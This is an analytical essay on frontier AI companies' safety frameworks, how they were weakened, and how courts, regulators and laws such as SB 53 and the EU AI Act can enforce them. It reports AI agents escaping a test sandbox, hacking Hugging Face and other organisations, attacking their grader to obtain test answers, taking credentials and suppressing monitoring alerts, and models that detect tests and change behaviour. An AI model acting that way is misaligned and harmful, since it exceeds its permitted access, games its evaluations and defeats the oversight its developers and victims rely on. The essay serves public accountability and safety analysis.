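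OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must also announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Two companies that followed this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but a third company without the rule could lead both to lower theirs. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that standards could weaken across the industry when developers measure risk against their competitors.

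### What the companies changed, and why

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

The next version, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams run frequent tests when they should have been improving the tests. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its stricter safeguards, Anthropic decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do so and that users getting around the filters were the greater danger.

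Anthropic made the largest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever safeguards fall behind. Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei an ultimatum over military use the same day, but Anthropic's stated reasons for the change concerned its rivals.

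Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) also said the new version would make its decisions more transparent, since it would now publish regular reports on its models' risks.

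Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Employees had assured at least one critic that the old policy was binding.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, but it had rivals in 2023 too and could have made the same argument then. By 2026 its models were much closer to the thresholds and it had far more revenue to lose, so keeping the promise was about to become expensive. Withdrawing a promise at that point makes a company's other promises harder to believe, even if its reasons are sincere.

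Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it might pause in situations the policy did not list, and it gave the trustees the right to request an outside review. In July it stopped promising the complete risk reports to all regular staff. At least 200 employees still receive them, while the others get a version with some sensitive material removed. Anthropic said it made this change because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive, but the change also means fewer people can notice if the public version is misleading.

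OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after safeguards. OpenAI added the clause on rivals in April 2025. It reasoned that a careless release by another company would raise the risk to everyone and reduce what its own safeguards could achieve. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company was quietly reducing its commitments, because the new version also dropped a requirement to test some customised models. OpenAI itself decides whether the clause's conditions are met, and it would be making that decision while losing customers to the rival.

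Google published a more detailed safety framework on 4 February 2025, the day it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Human Rights Watch said the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Fourteen months later, staff who asked Google to refuse classified work could no longer cite the company's pledge.

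### Grading the promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing and protection of their models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had kept them.

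The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst with 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, where companies averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and that they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the 16 companies did little model development of their own, so a few commitments barely applied to them.

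High scores are open to doubt as well. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports so that every company would be judged on what it chose to disclose. They therefore could not count OpenAI's exit agreements, which a news report had revealed.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

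Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Seven had nothing on internal audit. Anthropic scored well for naming an officer responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. These grades came two months before Anthropic rewrote its safety commitments, so they do not reflect its removal of the pause commitment or its new risk reports.

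*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments, and rates the voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. The ratings are one person's judgement, as Rost acknowledges. The paper's more useful point is that some recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour in response, so a company could follow its framework exactly, publish every result, and still misjudge how dangerous its model is.

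Scoring a published safety commitment can show whether it is clear enough for an outsider to notice a breach, but not what managers do when a breach would be profitable. To learn that, someone needs to see what happens inside the company while it is making an expensive decision.

### "Pace the frontier"

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to build their own successors. It supported a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

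Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

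He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult
- democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus as promising no more than that.

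### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. One way to meet it is if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, or two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly the main cause. If computing power and better methods normally made training nine times more effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times (nine times nine) more effective in a year.

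Anthropic rewrote this threshold on 8 July 2026 and made clear that a steady overall pace of progress would not meet it, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. The company reasoned that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself, and that a steady pace might continue without speeding up.

On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, a judgement based mainly on what it expected from future models. Its 2025 policy would have required it to show that adequate safeguards were in place before training or deploying further models that crossed such a threshold. The 2026 policy instead sets out plans for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and better attempts to break Anthropic's own filters.

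Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry as a whole have security strong enough to resist very capable attackers, including some backed by states, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level before continuing. Its two promises to delay probably don't apply either, because OpenAI is close behind or level with it and Anthropic would need strong evidence that all such competitors had contained the risk.

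It is also unclear whether the announcement makes outside review compulsory. The policy requires a review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic could argue that this term refers to future models that do not exist yet. In practice, Anthropic had already invited outside reviewers.

### What METR saw and the public did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed two parts of the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers the danger that a model might pursue harmful goals its developers had not intended. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

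The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, though not necessarily about the overall risk.

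METR received much more private data for its second review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then, nearly four months before Anthropic said they had.

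In a companion assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

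That is a reasonable concern, since a description of how to accelerate AI research would help a careless rival. It would also help any commercial competitor, so Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold it. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know that important material was redacted, but they have to trust METR about what that material shows.

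Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as a check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which is some evidence that METR can reach unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic said five days after METR's report that it had met the threshold, but the report may not have caused the announcement, since Anthropic had warned on 2 November that it might meet the threshold soon. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because a bank supervisor can order a bank to stop doing something, whereas METR can only publish its opinion, on terms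 it has agreed with the company.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced two delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress. As a first step towards the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

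Amodei wants the law to initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is adopting a wait only about a sixth to a quarter as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, sees the gap as a sign that investors are pressing Anthropic to keep up in the AI race. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

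Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer of a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. If AI escaped human control after six more generations, these waits would postpone that by 84 days, and the waits Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by 360 to 540 days. Both figures overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using older models while they wait. Häggström thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

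Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But his essay also gives a reason for Anthropic to do more on its own. He says that rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of those practices, and he concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic waited longer, other companies might therefore do the same and slow down a little. His best answer is that Anthropic would influence them less if it lost the lead by waiting. Nobody knows how long it could wait before that happened.

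The other delay was a bigger commercial sacrifice. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

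The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number does not measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests the company had work to do before it trained a more capable model.

Investors did not obviously punish the delay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before, were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is the first public example of the market reacting to Anthropic slowing down for safety, but one morning is weak evidence. Other news also moves share prices, and investors may value a six-week delay differently from a six-month one.

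### The Accord and the Paris Call

If a company wants its rivals to slow down as well, it needs an agreement with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Two agreements in autumn 2026 brought some developers together, but neither set a common pace.

| | White House commitments, 2023–24 | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
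| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | 16 companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Main promises | Testing, security, public reporting and research | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 for teams and auditors; 31 January 2027 for minimum standards | None |

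The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to the deadlines for safety teams and auditors. Amodei says the Accord also supports steps similar to putting evaluators inside companies.

Wang and colleagues recommended that voluntary commitments be specific, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results. The Accord does better on the first two than the 2023 commitments did, because it has dates and covers a smaller group. Outsiders can tell on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor, if the companies announce it. But the companies are due to name auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so at first the auditors will have no common standard to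 apply. The companies also hire the auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promoted by French President Emmanuel Macron, has the support of more countries but requires less of its signatories. According to The Next Web, it sets no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company could decide that outside testing was not "appropriate" for a particular model and still say it had kept its promise.

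Neither the deadlines announced under the Accord nor the reported terms of the Paris Call include a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic can therefore change or abandon its 14-day wait without breaking either agreement, and OpenAI and Google can use their new models for research on the day they finish training them.

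## How courts, regulators and shareholders can enforce a promise

Anthropic could probably abandon its 14-day wait lawfully by announcing the change. A company takes a bigger legal risk if it breaks a promise while leaving it on its website. Investors, attorneys general and regulators may be able to act against the company, although the people it endangered usually cannot.

Suppose the developer in the invented launch case is a public benefit corporation listed in the United States. In its safety framework, it promises to run trials with volunteers and improve its filters before releasing a model whose first biological tests were ambiguous. The company does neither, launches on 1 March without changing the framework, and earns the extra $2 billion.

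### Shareholders who think the board chose profit

Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, stock worth $2 million if that is less.

In a company worth $1 trillion, $2 million is about 0.0002% of the stock. At Anthropic's offer price, it is about 24,000 shares, and many Anthropic employees will hold that many once they fully own their stock awards. OpenAI is unlisted, so its shareholders need the full 2%, worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation. A listing would lower that threshold to $2 million.

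Proving the case is much harder, because Delaware law protects informed, disinterested directors unless no sensible person would approve their decision. A board that had read the test results and worried about the rival's April launch would probably win. A shareholder would have a better case if managers had hidden the results, because the directors would then have decided without knowing the danger. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest, even if the company's own launch made those shares more valuable.

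A shareholder who won might not get any money. Unless a director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, Delaware does not treat a failure to balance competing interests as disloyalty or bad faith, so a charter can excuse directors from paying damages. A judge could still order the board to stop or reconsider, but that would be little use after the model's release.

Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose, including objective facts and the standards it used. The company does not have to publish this report unless its charter or bylaws require it. If a report praised the volunteer trials and someone later learned that they never happened, the report would be useful evidence.

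Shareholders can also sue the directors of any Delaware company for failing to supervise it, without meeting the $2 million minimum. They must show bad faith, for instance that the board never tried to monitor a vital risk or knowingly ignored warnings. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let such a case proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes, partly because the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle it. The directors of an AI developer with an active safety committee would be harder to sue this way, unless the committee had seen clear signs of danger and done nothing.

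### Investors whom the company misled

Under securities law, people who buy shares can sue the company if its prospectus contains an important false statement or is misleading because it omits a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that ran the sale can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for prospectuses, as Anthropic stated on the cover of its own.

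A buyer can recover damages of at most the difference between the offer price and what the shares are later worth. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83. If the price fell to $60 because a safety claim in the prospectus proved false, those buyers could seek up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion in total. At the 30 November price of about $99, they would have nothing to recover.

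Buyers must also show that their shares came from that offering. The Supreme Court confirmed this rule in 2023 in a case about the messaging company Slack, whose registered and unregistered shares had gone on sale together. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their own shares on the first day, so someone who bought on the exchange might struggle to prove where their shares came from.

A different rule covers false statements a company makes to the market after listing, including those in a safety framework or a chief executive's essay. Investors must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The statement must also be specific enough for a court to check, such as "we completed the volunteer trials before release". "We take safety seriously" is too vague.

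A promise is false only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it, or later claimed to be keeping it while breaking it. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 does not show that it was lying in 2023. The invented developer is in more trouble because it kept telling investors that it ran trials it had skipped.

The SEC can also sue. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle SEC charges that after the 737 MAX crashes it had misled investors about the plane's safety. For a frontier developer, the investigators' power to demand internal test results would matter more than a fine of that size.

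Companies protect themselves with warnings. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". An investor who has read that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe can hardly complain that the company hid the possibility. Similarly, a company that warns it may change its safety policy has not deceived anyone by changing it. Congress gave listed companies legal protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings. It excluded initial public offerings, but judges apply a similar principle to them.

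A warning does not protect a company if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. Alphabet told investors that security failures could damage its business but did not disclose that it had found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that exposed users' data. The Ninth Circuit let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. OpenAI hopes to list in 2027, and its prospectus could not safely say that its agents "may" escape their test environment if they have already escaped many times.

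Securities law does little about a danger that investors are willing to accept. If the 1 March launch raises the developer's share price and no accident follows, its shareholders have lost nothing. If a terrorist uses the model, shareholders can recover their losses on the stock, but the victims have no claim under securities law.

### Votes on shareholder proposals

Shareholders can ask a company to change its conduct without alleging that it broke the law. Under SEC rules, someone who has held $25,000 of voting stock for one year, or $2,000 for three years, can put a proposal on the ballot at the annual meeting. A person who first bought Anthropic's shares when it listed will have to wait until at least November 2027 to submit one. The votes are almost always advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority.

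In 2025 shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft voted on proposals about AI or human rights, including requests for reports on training data and on misuse by customers. None passed. Microsoft's shareholders voted that December against the proposal from the 60 investors who had asked for better oversight of its customers. They also rejected a related request for a report on working in countries with serious human-rights problems, although Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the company's largest shareholders, supported it.

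Founders' votes make these results hard to compare. Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes, so a proposal he opposed that got 30% of all votes would have won 77% of everyone else's. At Microsoft, where no founder has control, the same 30% would mean most investors disagreed with the proposal. Alphabet's two founders can also defeat nearly anything they oppose. Counting only the votes that founders don't control gives a better idea of what investors want.

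Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily than before. SEC staff used to judge whether a company had good grounds for excluding a proposal. In November 2025 they stopped doing this in most cases for the proxy season ending in September 2026, so the first decision was left largely to the company. An investor who disagreed would have to go to court, even though the shareholder vote could not bind the board.

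A shareholder proposal can still be useful before a promise is broken. Investors could ask the hypothetical developer to report each year on which parts of its framework it had followed. If the board agreed, the report would be a specific public statement, and the company could be liable if the statement was false.

### The attack on Hugging Face

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest thing yet to a case about a broken safety promise. It concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox when agents running on those models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

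Mission Local reported that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Other cases soon became known. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents at RubyGems, a library of software code, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites and gained administrator access to OpenAI's system for storing passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

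Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta went further, subpoenaing the company in September and suing it in San Francisco on 16 November.

### What California has to prove

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly claims that OpenAI deceived the public and created a public nuisance. Attorney General Bonta already supervises OpenAI under his 2025 memorandum with the company, but the suit relies on general laws that apply to any business in the state.

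The deception claim depends on what OpenAI said about its testing. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. Bonta says OpenAI had removed safeguards for testing, broken its internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

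Under California's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta must show that the statements were likely to deceive ordinary people. He does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on its words, so his task is easier than an investor's. OpenAI could argue that its statements were too general to mislead, or that it had openly warned about dangerous models. The exact wording and what managers knew when they published it will both matter a great deal.

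To win the nuisance claim, Bonta must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, in this case the safety of computer networks. California courts have read this law broadly. Three paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after judges held that their promotion of lead paint had created a nuisance in people's homes. Other states' courts are warier. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it thought nuisance law was the wrong way to regulate a product. Bonta has the advantage that OpenAI was running the models itself when they caused the harm.

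### What California could win

California wants an order making OpenAI change its practices, which could matter more than any payment. A judge could require independent checks of the sandboxes, or forbid certain tests until OpenAI fixed the sandboxes. If OpenAI disobeyed, it could be punished for contempt of court. The lawsuit also gives Bonta another way to get documents. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and heavily redacted messages.

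He is also seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, and the return of money that people lost, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). According to Boone, he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the risky practices. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the models in the July attack were experimental.

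The penalties depend on what counts as one violation. If the judge counted 80 losses of control, the penalties would total $200,000, but counting every misleading message to customers could make them much larger. In a case about pelvic implants, California courts counted each of Johnson & Johnson's deceptive marketing communications and ordered the company to pay $302 million.

The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company. Any penalty on the foundation would come from charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect, so it would make more sense for the company to pay.

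OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

That reply is more useful against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim. If careful rivals also lose control of their agents, a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's testing unreasonable. But other companies' accidents do not make a false statement about constant oversight true. OpenAI's disclosures since July may persuade a judge to order fewer changes, though they do not show that its earlier statements were accurate. No court has yet decided these questions.

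### Other consumer cases

On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law, CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). They are seeking a court order but no money. Bonta can sue on behalf of the whole state, but since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that the practice they are challenging cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff to fight the practice, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare a lawsuit.

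The nonprofits use the companies' own warnings against them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. That warning protects Anthropic from investors' claims, but it also helps the nonprofits argue that the company's work endangers everyone. Companies might respond by writing less candidly about risk, but leaving out a known danger would expose them to investors' claims.

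The nonprofits are asking for much more than Bonta is. Bonta can point to a particular attack, a list of statements and the company's admission about its test failures. The nonprofits want a judge to restrain five companies because the companies' technology could cause a disaster, and the judge may well think legislators should decide that.

Boone counts at least eight other states that have sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children, giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging violence through ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and has named Altman personally. Being sued personally may get a chief executive's attention when a fine on the company would not. In Canada, British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT,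 according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive promises. It usually settles a first case with an order to stop, and the large penalties come if the company disobeys. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. That penalty was large enough to matter to Facebook, but it came seven years after the order.

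### Laws written for frontier AI

Consumer law punishes a company for misleading people about safety. Newer laws go further and require a developer to have a safety framework.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its framework, even if nobody was deceived. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the framework, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The hypothetical developer would therefore have broken SB 53 by skipping its promised trials.

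SB 53 lets a developer weaken the promises in its safety framework, but requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore avoid breaking a promise by rewriting the framework before a launch. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the kind of change the law allows.

Vague wording also helps developers. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A prosecutor would have to convince a judge that OpenAI had misread its own framework.

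| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models | Similar to California's | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and keep them secure |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
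| Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| Time in which Anthropic earns that much | 8 minutes | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes | 11 days |

The last row uses Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $185 million a day. The hypothetical developer gained $2 billion by launching early, 2,000 times the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation of SB 53. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an early draft of the law set the maximum at $10 million, but legislators reduced it. Even a $10 million fine would have been only 0.5% of the developer's gain. A company that obeys SB 53 probably does so because it fears bad publicity, angry staff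 or a wider investigation.

European fines are much bigger, but they are based on turnover in the previous financial year, which favours companies that grow quickly. A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue was about a twelfth of its present level, or roughly $5.7 billion a year. A 3% fine on that would be about $170 million, less than its current daily revenue. The limit rises sharply once the new revenue counts as the previous year's turnover.

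### The incident that California did not have to hear about

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and a state official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

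Legislators chose this limit in an amendment that restricted some types of incident to those causing actual harm, according to the analysis for the California Legislature. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks the veto was a mistake. A more modest amendment could require developers to report any agent that escapes and enters someone else's computers.

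SB 53 covers some failures that have not yet hurt anyone. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which is closer to this definition than the July attack was. Every three months, developers must also send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so officials, but not the public, could learn about dangerous testing before an accident.

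*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the general approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials some power to check it. But the paper argues that California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, although the call for more reporting is unlikely to suit those employers.

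New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to fix particular tests in a statute, but a weaker reason to keep fines small, since legislators could raise them without telling anyone how to build a model.

### Europe's code of practice

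The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

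Signing the code is voluntary, and breaking it is not itself an offence. The law also applies to Meta, which did not sign and has to show in some other way that it complies. A company that signs and then ignores its commitments loses its easiest way to prove it obeyed the law.

The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured. The Hugging Face attack fits this rule better than it fits California's definition. OpenAI could still argue that the Act does not cover an experimental model it had not offered in Europe.

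Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Withdrawal would worry a developer more than most fines, because the developer would lose all European sales of that model while the ban lasted. Neither the Commission under these powers nor California under SB 53 is publicly known to have fined a frontier developer.

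### The federal attempt to override the states

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that kept them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he needs a judge or Congress to do it. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were passing more of these laws.

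In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Developers reasonably object to following fifty different sets of rules. But if Congress removed the states' laws without replacing the duties they impose, a company could again break its own framework without breaking any law on AI. The exact wording would determine how far attorneys general could still use general consumer law.

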